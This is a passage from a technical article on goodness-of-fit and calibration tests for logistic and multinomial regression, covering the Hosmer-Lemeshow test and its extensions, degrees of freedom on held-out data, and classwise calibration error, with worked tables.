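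The difference is larger when the model omits an interaction. With 1,000 cases, Ebrahim and colleagues found that a test by Tsiatis, which groups cases by their inputs, detected a missing interaction 90 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. However, a model with a missing interaction can still be nearly calibrated, because its errors largely cancel among cases with the same predicted risk. Low power to detect missing interactions is therefore a serious fault in a test of whether the regression has the right form, but a much smaller one in a test of calibration.

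A few bad records hardly affect the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which gives it an advantage over some other tests. Ebrahim and colleagues fitted a correct model to 1,000 cases after multiplying one case's input by −4, as a recording error might. The false rejection rate rose to 25 per cent for the GiViTI test and 37 per cent for Stukel's test, another sensitive check of the curve's shape, but stayed at 5 per cent for the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. In a bin of 100 cases, one absurd prediction can shift the gap between observed and expected counts by at most one case, whereas tests that weight each case by its predicted log odds may give that prediction great influence.

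Most of the recommended tests also have a narrower use. As Ebrahim and El-Kotory set them out, all but GiViTI assume that the analyst fitted a logistic regression to the same cases. GiViTI has separate reference distributions for data used in fitting and held-out data, and mixing them up is costly. When Ebrahim used the held-out version on fitted data, it rejected correct models 0.05 per cent of the time in one design instead of 5, and missed nearly all slight misfits. (In the same simulations, the e-value test, which was also built for held-out data, almost never rejected either.)

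### A modification for asymmetric curves

The logistic curve is symmetric, approaching 1 in the same way as it approaches 0, but some outcomes don't follow this pattern. In a 1935 experiment, the entomologist Chester Bliss exposed 481 flour beetles to eight doses of carbon disulphide. At the highest doses, the death rate approached 1 faster than the logistic curve fitted to the data. Statisticians say such data need a different link, the function that relates the probability to the weighted sum of the inputs.

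Ebrahim and colleagues modify the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic to detect some of these errors more often:

$$EF = \hat{C} - \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{(1-2\bar{p}_g)(O_g-E_g)}{n_g\,\bar{p}_g(1-\bar{p}_g)}$$

The squared gap in a bin is the sum of each case's squared error and the products of the errors of every pair of cases. The subtracted term removes the part of the statistic that varies with the squared errors of single cases. The rest measures whether cases with similar predictions tend to err in the same direction, which is what miscalibration means. The degrees of freedom stay the same.

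The correction raises the statistic when low-risk bins have fewer outcomes than expected or high-risk bins have more, and lowers it in the opposite situations. Whether it adds power therefore depends on the type of miscalibration. With a rare outcome and 1,000 cases, it added 16.5 percentage points of power against one asymmetric curve but lost 12 points against an omitted squared term. Across 75 combinations of design, type of miscalibration and sample size, the power of the two tests differed by more than one point in only 33. The theory predicted a gain in 18 of those 33, and the modified test had more power in all 18.

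The modified test's gain in power can still be large. Ebrahim and colleagues kept the real inputs of 1,000 burn patients and simulated their deaths from an asymmetric curve. The ordinary test detected the misfit about 1 per cent of the time or less, and the modified test detected it 19 to 31 per cent of the time. With a curve that bent the other way, the modified test detected the misfit less often than the ordinary test, by 2 to 7 percentage points. On the actual beetle data, the modification made little difference, lowering the p-value from 0.124 to 0.098.

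An analyst who has a particular asymmetry in mind can work out beforehand which version of the test is more powerful. Running both and reporting the more convenient p-value would create the same problem as searching through bins.

### Calibration curves and reporting

Advice on assessing the calibration of clinical prediction models has moved from tests towards curves. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration curve instead of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, because the test has low power and its p-value does not show the type or extent of miscalibration. Kramer and Zimmerman would keep the test but want readers to consider it alongside the number of patients, the observed and predicted risks in each decile, and other measures of calibration. Ebrahim and El-Kotory suggest using at least two of the tests they recommend, together with a smoothed calibration curve. Their approach needs a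 rule, set in advance, for combining the p-values, because rejecting a model whenever either of two tests is significant can raise the false rejection rate to nearly 10 per cent.

A simple numerical summary of the curve comes from fitting one more logistic regression, of the outcomes on the predicted log odds:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. When b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, as happens with overfitting. When b is above 1, they are not extreme enough, as happens in penalised models. With b fixed at 1, a positive a means that the predictions are too low overall. As the sample grows, the estimates of a and b become more precise, whereas the p-value for a miscalibrated model tends towards zero. However, a and b can't reveal a curved error, and they are always exactly 0 and 1 for an ordinary logistic regression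 evaluated on the data used to fit it.

A curve drawn without a measure of uncertainty can also mislead. Ebrahim and El-Kotory return to the low-birth-weight model without interactions, which passed all five of their recommended tests, with p-values from 0.12 to 0.94. But its smoothed curve waved around the diagonal and dipped below it at predicted risks of 0.4 to 0.5. The curve moved closer to the diagonal when they added the two interactions, so they conclude that the wave was real. However, the improvement may be due to overfitting. In Ebrahim's thesis, the 95 per cent GiViTI belt for the model without interactions contains the diagonal everywhere, so chance could account for the wave.

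## The extension to multinomial logistic regression

When an outcome has K ≥ 3 classes, a model gives each case K probabilities instead of one, so there is no longer an obvious way to sort the cases.

### Separate two-class tests

For years analysts avoided the problem by splitting up the model. They chose one class as the baseline, paired each of the other K − 1 classes with it, fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the cases in each pair, and tested each fit separately. Hosmer and Lemeshow suggested this approach in their textbook, according to Goeman's *Statistical methods for microarray data* (2006).

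If the multinomial model is correct, each two-class model is correct too. The multinomial model describes the ratio of each class's probability to the baseline's, p_k/p_1, and removing the cases in all other classes doesn't change that ratio.

But each two-class model has its own coefficients, which differ somewhat from those of the multinomial model, so none of the tests examines the probabilities that the analyst will actually use. Each test also discards part of the data. And K − 1 tests give a correct model K − 1 chances to fail. With ten classes and nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level, at least one would reject a correct model 37 per cent of the time. (The real tests share the baseline cases, so they are not quite independent.)

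### One sort and one table

Fagerland, Hosmer and Bofin (2008), in *Multinomial goodness-of-fit tests for logistic regression models*, keep the multinomial model whole and sort the cases only once. The analyst chooses a reference class, here class 1, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each case, compute 1 − p_1, the predicted probability of belonging to any class other than the reference.
2. Sort the cases by this number and cut the list into G bins of about n/G cases each.
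3. In each bin g, count the cases that belong to each class k. This gives the observed counts O_gk.
4. Add up the predicted probabilities of each class over the bin to get the expected counts E_gk.
5. Calculate Pearson's statistic for the whole table of G rows and K columns:

$$C = \sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}}$$

6. Read the p-value from a chi-squared distribution with (G − 2)(K − 1) degrees of freedom.

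With two classes, this is the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test. The double sum becomes the two-term formula for Ĉ, and the degrees of freedom become G − 2. On the 189 births, it gives the same value, 9.65, with eight degrees of freedom.

The factor K − 1 arises because the K gaps in a bin must add up to zero, so any K − 1 of them determine the last. The factor G − 2 carries over from the two-class test, on the view that fitting removes about two degrees of freedom for each of the K − 1 free classes.

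### Health insurance for 615 people

A common teaching dataset records which of three kinds of health insurance people had. Of the 615 people in the analysis, 293 had an indemnity plan, which reimburses medical bills, 277 had a prepaid plan, which charges a fixed amount in advance, and 45 had no insurance. The model predicts the kind of insurance from age and from whether the person is white. With indemnity as the reference class and ten bins, the table looks like this (each pair of numbers gives the observed and the expected count):

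| Bin | Highest 1 − p₁ | People | Indemnity | Prepaid | Uninsured | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.456 | 62 | 34 / 34.75 | 26 / 22.74 | 2 / 4.51 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 61 | 28 / 32.62 | 27 / 23.93 | 6 / 4.45 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.487 | 62 | 26 / 32.21 | 30 / 25.26 | 6 / 4.53 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 61 | 33 / 30.82 | 21 / 25.72 | 7 / 4.45 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 0.507 | 62 | 37 / 30.78 | 24 / 26.69 | 1 / 4.52 | 4.27 |
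| 6 | 0.517 | 61 | 32 / 29.77 | 24 / 26.78 | 5 / 4.45 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 62 | 37 / 29.71 | 22 / 27.78 | 3 / 4.51 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 0.548 | 61 | 23 / 28.43 | 32 / 28.14 | 6 / 4.43 | 2.12 |
| 9 | 0.650 | 62 | 27 / 23.61 | 28 / 33.71 | 7 / 4.68 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 0.691 | 61 | 16 / 20.29 | 43 / 36.25 | 2 / 4.46 | 3.52 |

In bin 5, the indemnity plans contribute (37 − 30.78)²/30.78 = 1.26, the prepaid plans 0.27 and the uninsured 2.74, for a total of 4.27. The contributions from all ten bins add up to 25.04. With (10 − 2)(3 − 1) = 16 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.069, so the test narrowly fails to reject the model at the 5 per cent level.

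The uninsured are 7 per cent of the people but account for 10.3 of the statistic's 25.04, which is normal because a rare class contributes more to the statistic than a common one. When the predictions are correct and nearly equal within a bin, a class with average probability p̄ adds about 1 − p̄ per bin on average, because the variance of its count is n_g p̄(1 − p̄) and the formula divides by n_g p̄. Before any allowance for fitting, this is 0.93 for the uninsured, 0.55 for prepaid plans and 0.52 for indemnity plans, which add up to K − 1 = 2.

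The prepaid counts show a pattern that the p-value does not reflect. The first three bins contain 83 prepaid plans, where the model predicted 71.9, and the next four contain 91, where it predicted 107.0. The errors run in the same direction in neighbouring bins, which might mean that the true effect of age is curved. This pattern was noticed only by looking at the table, so it is a reason to try a curved term but not evidence that one is needed.

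### Simulations of the degrees of freedom

As in the two-class test, the number of degrees of freedom is based on simulation. Fagerland and colleagues generated data from correct multinomial models and found that a chi-squared distribution with (G − 2)(K − 1) degrees of freedom approximated their statistic well. They compared it with two tests that don't use bins. The first used Pearson's statistic computed from individual cases, with n(K − 1) degrees of freedom, and behaved erratically. The second standardised Pearson's statistic by its mean and standard deviation, and the result followed the normal distribution reasonably well, with a few exceptions. The binned test's power to detect a wrong model was low with 100 cases and satisfactory with 400.

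Song and Jung (2013) say in *Comparison of Goodness-of-Fit Tests using Grouping Strategies for Multinomial Logit Regression Model* that the check of the reference distribution had covered only three classes and one input. They extended it to four and five classes and to two inputs, with 100 or 400 cases, five or ten bins, and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 or from −6 to 6. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of the 32 combinations.

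In 25 of the 32 combinations, the test rejected the correct model between 3.3 and 6.2 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level. In the other seven, the rate was higher, up to 9.1 per cent. All seven had the widely spread inputs, which make some classes almost impossible for many cases and push some expected counts close to zero.

Song and Jung also tried two older proposals, and the results give good independent support for (G − 2)(K − 1). Bull's 1994 test uses the same formula but subtracts only two degrees of freedom in total, leaving G(K − 1) − 2. Pigeon and Heyse's rescaled statistic uses (G − 1)(K − 1). With four classes and ten bins, these rules give 28 and 27 degrees of freedom, compared with 24 under Fagerland and colleagues' rule. The mean of a chi-squared variable equals its degrees of freedom, so the simulated means show which rule is right. With one input, both older statistics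 averaged between 24.1 and 24.5. Both tests therefore used thresholds that were too high, and in most settings they rejected correct models too rarely.

Pearson's statistic, computed from individual cases, rejected correct four-class models between 0 and 21 per cent of the time. The printed rates for five classes reach 100 per cent, which looks like an error. With 400 cases, the statistic averaged about 1,598, almost exactly the correct 1,600 degrees of freedom. A rate of 100 per cent makes sense only if Song and Jung used the 1,200 degrees of freedom that apply to four classes.

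They measured power by leaving a term out of a four-class model. The table gives the percentage of wrong models that the test of Fagerland and colleagues rejected when the inputs ran from −6 to 6.

| Omitted term | Its coefficient | 100 cases, 5 bins | 100 cases, 10 bins | 400 cases, 5 bins | 400 cases, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.05 | 19.8 | 13.2 | 76.0 | 64.1 |
| Square | 0.1 | 61.5 | 48.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
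| Interaction | 0.2 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 45.6 | 53.9 |
| Interaction | 0.6 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 83.5 | 87.7 |

These results agree with the ratings of "low" at 100 cases and "satisfactory" at 400, but only for large errors. Over this range of inputs, even the smallest omitted squared term shifts the log odds by up to 1.8. When the inputs ran from −1 to 1 and the omitted term shifted the log odds by at most 0.5, the test detected the omission about 10 per cent of the time with 400 cases. The detection rates for interactions are also somewhat inflated, because with two widely spread inputs the test rejected even correct models 7.5 to 9.1 per cent of the time.

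In a third experiment, the fitted model had no inputs. The test rejected it 13 to 17 per cent of the time with five bins and 8 to 12 per cent with ten, however strong the omitted effect was. A model that gives everybody the overall class frequencies is calibrated, so a calibration test should not count it as bad, although Song and Jung treat these results as a failure to detect a bad model. The rates exceed 5 per cent because a model without inputs has only K − 1 intercepts, so fitting removes one degree of freedom per free class instead of two. The statistic then has (G − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom, and a test using the usual threshold should reject about 15 per cent of the time with five bins and 11 per cent with ten, which agrees with the observed rates.

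### One cell that decides the result

Silva Filho and colleagues work through a toy example of the test with 30 cases, three classes and five bins. Each pair again gives the observed and expected counts.

| Bin | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 5.9 | 1 / 0.7 | 3 / 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 / 3.1 | 2 / 0.6 | 1 / 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 / 2.47 | 3 / 1.77 | 1 / 2.77 |
| 4 | 2 / 1.1 | 3 / 3.1 | 2 / 2.8 |
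| 5 | 0 / 0.0 | 1 / 1.2 | 3 / 2.8 |

They obtain C = 25.3 with (5 − 2)(3 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.0003, which looks like strong evidence against calibration.

The survey's printed formula gives 50.6 instead, because it contains the term (O − E)²/E twice. The repeated term seems to be left over from the two-term formula for two classes. The survey's arithmetic correctly counts each cell once.

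Two thirds of the statistic comes from a single cell. In bin 1, the expected number of class 3 cases was 0.4 and the observed number was three, which contributes (3 − 0.4)²/0.4 = 16.9. The other 14 cells together contribute 8.4. If each of the seven cases in the bin had the same chance of belonging to class 3, three or more would do so in about one in 180 samples. Under the normal approximation behind the chi-squared distribution, a gap this large would occur once in 40,000 samples. So there is some evidence of miscalibration, but much less than the p-value suggests.

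Silva Filho and colleagues present the example only as an illustration and advise against using the test on such small samples. They also test the same 30 cases with a method that needs no chi-squared distribution. It keeps the predictions fixed, draws a new class for every case from its own predicted probabilities, and recalculates a measure of miscalibration. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the measure gets when the predictions are right. With the average gap between predicted and observed class frequencies as the measure, the p-value was 0.016.

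Small expected counts are a bigger problem with several classes than with two, because the same cases are spread over more cells. In the insurance table, all ten expected counts for the uninsured, a third of the table's expected counts, are below 5, so the table fails Cochran's rule. Fagerland and Hosmer (2017), in *How to test for goodness of fit in ordinal logistic regression models*, consider that rule too strict. They suggest checking that at least 80 per cent of the expected counts exceed 1, though they stress that this advice rests on a limited number of simulations, all with ordered classes. The insurance table easily passes this check, but the toy example fails because only 11 of its 15 expected counts exceed 1.

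### Held-out data with several classes

The rule (G − 2)(K − 1), like G − 2, applies only when the analyst tests the model on the cases used to fit it. On held-out data, each bin contributes about K − 1 to the statistic when the predictions are calibrated, so the test has about G(K − 1) degrees of freedom.

Using the wrong number of degrees of freedom distorts the test more as the number of classes grows. It understates the mean of the statistic by 2(K − 1), while the standard deviation is √(2G(K − 1)). The mean is therefore too low by √(2(K − 1)/G) standard deviations, which for ten bins is 0.45 with two classes and 1.34 with ten. The next table shows the consequences at the 5 per cent level with ten bins.

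| Classes | (G − 2)(K − 1) | Threshold it gives | G(K − 1) | Correct threshold | Calibrated predictions rejected with the wrong threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 15.5 | 10 | 18.3 | 11% |
| 3 | 16 | 26.3 | 20 | 31.4 | 16% |
| 10 | 72 | 92.8 | 90 | 113.1 | 40% |

The last column is the probability that a chi-squared variable with G(K − 1) degrees of freedom exceeds the threshold for (G − 2)(K − 1). With ten classes, the statistic for perfectly calibrated predictions averages 90 and the wrong threshold is 92.8, so the test rejects them almost half the time. For the insurance data, a statistic of 25.04 on held-out cases would have a p-value of 0.20 with G(K − 1) degrees of freedom, instead of 0.069 with (G − 2)(K − 1).

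Software does not make this correction unless the user asks for it. In Stata, the option "outsample" adjusts the degrees of freedom of the two-class test for cases outside the fitting sample, and the add-on command mlogitgof has an option with the same name for the multinomial test. SAS uses (G − r)(K − 1) with r = 2 by default. Users can set r to 0 to get the degrees of freedom for held-out data, or enter the degrees of freedom directly. R Documentation's *Hosmer-Lemeshow Tests for Logistic Regression Models* describes the function logitgof, which accepts only the outcomes, the predictions, the number of bins and whether the classes are ordered. For held-out data, users have to calculate the p-value separately from the statistic it returns.

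Sometimes the test cases are only part of the fitting sample. Testing the insurance model with eight bins on the 291 people under 40 gives a statistic of 14.39. Since these people are just under half of those used for fitting, the restrictions from fitting apply only partly, and the number of degrees of freedom lies between (8 − 2) × 2 = 12 and 8 × 2 = 16. The p-value is therefore between 0.28 and 0.57, so the test does not reject the model.

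G(K − 1) is itself only approximate, and with several classes the approximation can be poor. Let v_gk be the variance of the predicted probabilities of class k within bin g, and p̄_gk their mean. On held-out data with correct predictions, the bin's expected contribution is

$$(K-1)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{v_{gk}}{\bar p_{gk}}.$$

In the two-class test, sorting keeps v small because cases in the same bin have similar predictions. The multinomial test sorts only by the predicted probability of the reference class, so the probabilities of the other classes can differ widely within a bin. Suppose class 1 is the reference class, and half the cases in a bin have the prediction (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and half have (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Every case has the same probability for class 1, but the bin's expected contribution to the test statistic is 1.73 instead of 2.

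For a confident classifier with many classes, the loss is far larger. Take a bin in which every case gives 0.9 to one class and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If each of the nine classes other than the reference gets the 0.9 equally often, the bin contributes 2.6 on average instead of 9. A test with 90 degrees of freedom would then almost never reject correct predictions, and would miss many incorrect ones. So the false rejection rate of 40 per cent in the table applies when cases in the same bin have similar predictions for every class. For a neural network that is nearly certain about most images, the test would reject too rarely. On held-out data, the analyst can avoid both problems by applying the resampling method to C itself, drawing new classes from the predicted probabilities and counting how often C is at least as large as the observed value.

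### Choosing the reference class

The choice of baseline does not change the probabilities that a multinomial logistic regression predicts, but it does affect the test because it changes the order of the cases. For example, sorting by 1 − p_1 puts a case with prediction (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) before one with (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), while sorting by 1 − p_3 puts it after. Different cases then share a bin, and errors that cancel within a bin under one baseline may not cancel under another.

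The developers of the test report that the choice of reference class usually matters little but can matter a great deal in particular datasets. They advise running the test with two or more reference classes when in doubt, and they suggest avoiding reference classes with few cases.

Song and Jung provide an example, although they present it for another purpose. They fitted a model to data from 1,137 patients who had suffered a stroke or a brief loss of blood flow to the brain. The model used age, body mass index, blood pressure and a measure of arterial stiffness to predict where in the brain, if anywhere, the patient had tiny bleeds. They calculated the same sum of (O − E)²/E four times, sorting the patients by a different class each time. Their p-values for three of the four sums use Bull's degrees of freedom, which are too high, so the p-values below all use (G − 2)(K − 1).

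| Class used for sorting | Patients in it | Statistic, 5 bins | p-value | Statistic, 10 bins | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bleeds | 787 | 8.0 | 0.53 | 30.0 | 0.18 |
| Outside the lobes | 248 | 20.2 | 0.017 | 35.7 | 0.06 |
| In the lobes | 36 | 9.0 | 0.44 | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Both places | 66 | 11.8 | 0.22 | 25.7 | 0.37 |

With five bins, the p-value falls from 0.53 to 0.017 when the second class replaces the first as the reference. An analyst who used the largest class as the reference would accept the model. One who tried all four classes and reported the smallest p-value would reject it, but testing four references requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.017 by four, giving 0.07.

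When Song and Jung used a model with a single input instead, the four statistics were nearly equal with five bins and identical with ten. With one input, the probability of each class often rises or falls steadily as the input increases, in which case every reference class puts the observations in the same order or its reverse. This may partly explain why the choice of reference class seems harmless in simulations with one input.

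### Ordered classes

Some classes have a natural order, such as mild, moderate and severe pain. The commonest model for such outcomes, the proportional odds model, gives each input a single coefficient that applies at every boundary between classes, instead of K − 1 separate ones. Fagerland and Hosmer adapt the test by sorting the cases by their predicted average class,

$$p_1 + 2p_2 + \dots + Kp_K,$$

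so this version needs no reference class. The table and the statistic stay the same, but there are (G − 2)(K − 1) + (K − 2) degrees of freedom. This equals G(K − 1) − K, which makes sense if the K − 1 intercepts cost one degree of freedom each and the shared coefficients cost about one more between them.

Fagerland and Hosmer applied the test to 189 births, divided into four weight classes, with the mother's weight, race, smoking and earlier premature labours as inputs. The statistic was 24.71 with 26 degrees of freedom (p = 0.54). A deliberately poor model that used only age and smoking failed the test (p = 0.023). They recommend using two other kinds of test alongside this one, because it works best when the misfit comes from a continuous input rather than a categorical one.

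Their Stata command sorts cases with the same score by observed class and then fills every bin to nearly the same size. This can create gaps between observed and expected counts even when the predictions are calibrated, as with tied predictions in the two-class test. SAS keeps tied cases in the same bin.

### A test without a reference class

Goeman presents a test, developed with Saskia le Cessie, that uses neither bins nor a reference class. It extends the le Cessie-van Houwelingen test to several classes and is identical to it when there are two. For each class k, every case has a residual, which is 1 or 0 depending on whether the case belongs to the class, minus the predicted probability. The test replaces each residual with the average over all cases whose inputs lie within a chosen distance, then squares and adds up the results:

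$$Q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_{ij}\,(y_{jk}-p_{jk})\Big]^2$$

Here u_ij is the weight of case j in the average for case i. Q is large when the prediction errors for neighbouring cases are in the same direction. The p-value comes from a scaled chi-squared distribution with the same mean and variance as Q.

This is a score test, which measures how quickly the fit would improve if the model allowed neighbouring cases to share a small unexplained deviation. It has the greatest possible power against small deviations of that kind.

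Goeman and le Cessie simulated 108 cases with three classes and three inputs, each taking the values −1, 0 and 1. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejected the correct model 6.1 per cent of the time. When they added a squared term to one class and left it out of the fitted model, the test detected the omission 14.8 per cent of the time with a coefficient of 1, 48.7 per cent with 2 and 80.0 per cent with 3. These rates are not comparable with Song and Jung's because the simulation designs were different.

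They also applied the test to measurements of three enzymes in 218 patients, each with one of four liver diseases. For the model with the raw measurements, Q was 8.41, compared with an expected value of 2.78 and a standard deviation of 1.27, and the p-value was 0.001. After they took logarithms of the enzyme levels, the p-value rose to 0.37. The result depended little on the distance that defined a neighbour. The raw model failed the test at six of the seven distances they tried, and the model with logarithms passed at all seven.

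Q is a sum over classes, so its parts can show which classes a model fits poorly. In the liver data, the model fit the three kinds of hepatitis poorly, but there was no clear sign of misfit in cirrhosis. Measuring distance by one enzyme at a time suggested that two of the three enzymes were the cause. However, the test needs the inputs as well as the predictions, and its reference distribution assumes a multinomial logistic regression fitted to the same cases. It therefore can't assess a neural network from predicted probabilities and outcomes alone, which are all that C requires.

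## The class-by-class statistic used in machine learning

An analyst can avoid choosing a reference class, and still need only predictions and outcomes, by binning the cases again for each class. Mortier and colleagues describe this version of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. It starts by sorting all cases by their predicted probability of class 1, cutting the list into G equally filled bins, and comparing the observed and expected numbers of class 1 cases in each bin. It then sorts the same cases by their probability of class 2, cuts new bins and compares the class 2 counts, and so on up to class K. The statistic adds up all the results:

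$$C_{\text{cw}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}}$$

This formula looks the same as Fagerland and colleagues' formula, but "bin g" now refers to a different set of cases for each class. A case with the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) might be in the ninth bin for class 1, the fourth for class 2 and the second for class 3.

With two classes, the statistic equals the original Ĉ. Sorting by 1 − p reverses the order of the cases, so both classes have the same bins if the bins are equal in size and no tied predictions are split between bins. In each bin, class 1 contributes the first term of the two-term formula and class 2 contributes the second. For the 189 births, the sum is again 9.65.

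Mortier and colleagues credit Fagerland and colleagues with finding that the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (G − 2)(K − 1) degrees of freedom. But Fagerland and colleagues simulated a statistic that bins the cases only once, and they tested each model on the data used to fit it. Mortier and colleagues bin the cases more than once and use a separate validation set.

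### Proportions instead of counts

The formula that Mortier and colleagues print also has a different scale. They define the observed and expected values in a bin as proportions, dividing each count by the number of cases in the bin. If a bin holds m cases, O = mo and E = mp, where o and p are the proportions, and so

$$\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}=m\,\frac{(o-p)^2}{p}.$$

The printed statistic leaves out the factor m, the number of cases in each bin. With 1,000 cases and ten bins, m is 100, so the printed statistic is 100 times too small to compare with a chi-squared table.

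A test that used the printed formula with that table would almost never reject anything. For three classes and ten bins, the threshold with 16 degrees of freedom is 26.3. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for a class in a bin of 100 cases and the true frequency is 0.6. This bin contributes 30²/30 = 30 if the formula uses counts, but 0.3 if it uses proportions. With proportions, 30 bins as bad as this one would add up to 9, which is still below the threshold.

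This doesn't affect Mortier and colleagues' own experiments, because they never look the statistic up in a table. Anyone who implements the test from the formula should restore the counts first.

### The distribution for calibrated predictions

Suppose the data are held out, the predictions are correct, and the statistic uses counts. As in the test with a single sort, class k then contributes 1 − p̄_gk − v_gk/p̄_gk per bin on average, where p̄_gk and v_gk are the mean and variance of its predicted probabilities in the bin. There are GK such terms. The means p̄_gk add up to G, because the bins are equally filled and each case's probabilities add up to 1. The statistic therefore has the mean

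$$G(K-1)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{v_{gk}}{\bar p_{gk}}.$$

The statistic's mean is close to G(K − 1) when the predictions within each bin are similar. Sorting the cases separately for each class, by their predicted probability of that class, helps keep the predictions in a bin similar. The confident classifier, for example, gives 0.9 to one of ten equally common classes. With ten bins, the cases given 0.9 for a class exactly fill that class's top bin, so no bin mixes different predictions and the mean is 90. If the analyst bins the cases only once, by their predicted probability of the reference class, the mean is about 33.

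A mean of G(K − 1) is not enough to make the distribution chi-squared. When all cases are binned once, each case belongs to a single bin, so the counts in different bins are independent. Here every case belongs to K bins, one for each class. If a case turns out to belong to class 1, it raises a class 1 count and can't raise any other, which ties the bins together. For two different classes k and l, the covariance between a bin for k and a bin for l is

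$$\operatorname{Cov}(O_{gk},O_{hl})=-\sum_{i\in\text{both bins}}p_{ik}\,p_{il}.$$

It depends on how many cases the two bins share and on their predictions, so it varies from one classifier to another.

With large expected counts, the statistic behaves like a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables with one degree of freedom each. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the statistic's mean. The distribution is exactly chi-squared only if every weight is 0 or 1. Otherwise the statistic has a smaller variance than a chi-squared variable with the same mean.

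The difference can be noticeable with few classes. Suppose there are three classes and ten bins, and all predicted probabilities stay near one third but rank the cases differently for each class. The statistic then has a mean of 20, but its variance is about 28 instead of 40. A test with G(K − 1) = 20 degrees of freedom would reject calibrated predictions slightly less than 3 per cent of the time, and one with the credited 16 degrees of freedom would reject them about 12 per cent of the time. For ten classes under the same conditions, using G(K − 1) degrees of freedom gives a rejection rate of about 4 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes.

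### A thousand classes

The more serious problem with many classes is that most bins contain almost no images of the class being tested. The validation set for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, has 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. For each class, ten equally filled bins hold 5,000 images each. Even if the 50 images of the class were spread evenly over these bins, each expected count would be only five, the usual minimum.

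An accurate classifier concentrates a class's expected count in one bin. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives each image a probability of 0.9 for one class. For any given class, about 50 images then have a predicted probability of 0.9, and the other 49,950 have a probability close to zero. Suppose also that the top bin has an expected count of 49.5 and the other nine share the remaining 0.5, with the count halving from each of the nine to the next. The lowest bin then has an expected count of about 0.001.

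If one image of the class falls in that bin, it adds about 1,000 to the statistic. This is unlikely for any particular class, but with 1,000 classes it should happen about once per test set.

The total still has a mean of about 9,200, not far below G(K − 1) = 9,990. But its standard deviation is about 1,400, compared with 141 for a chi-squared variable with 9,990 degrees of freedom. In this example, a few stray images would determine the result, and the test would reject a perfectly calibrated classifier about one time in five with G(K − 1) degrees of freedom and about three times in four with (G − 2)(K − 1).

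The bins are also badly placed for detecting overconfidence, the most common fault of neural networks. Suppose the classifier still assigns a probability of 0.9 to its chosen class but is right only 80 per cent of the time. Of the 50 images in a class, 40 now have a prediction of 0.9 for it, and the other ten are scattered among the images with tiny predictions. Since the top bin contains nearly 5,000 of those images, it includes about nine of the ten. Its observed count is 49 and its expected count is 49.5, so it adds almost nothing to the statistic.

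*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes a measure that drops predictions below a threshold, so that tiny probabilities don't fill the bins, and then divides the rest into bins with equal numbers of predictions. In the example, the analyst could then compare the 0.9 predictions directly with their outcomes, but 50 images per class would still be too few for ten bins.

### Classwise expected calibration error

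Machine-learning papers more often report the classwise expected calibration error, which measures the same gaps without squaring or standardising them:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{cw}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{n_{gk}}{n}\left|o_{gk}-p_{gk}\right|=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left|O_{gk}-E_{gk}\right|$$

Here n_gk is the number of cases in the bin. The bins usually have equal widths instead of equal numbers of cases.

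Silva Filho and colleagues calculate it for the same 30 cases they use to demonstrate the test of Fagerland and colleagues. The next table shows their bins with the gaps converted to counts, and adds what each bin would contribute to the class-by-class statistic.

| Class | Predicted probability | Cases | Observed | Expected | Absolute gap | Contribution to statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
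| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 3 | 2.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 2 | 5.40 | 3.40 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 15 | 5 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 8.17 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 12 | 4 | 4.17 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 4 | 1.10 | 2.90 | 7.65 |
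| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 11 | 2 | 3.87 | 1.87 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

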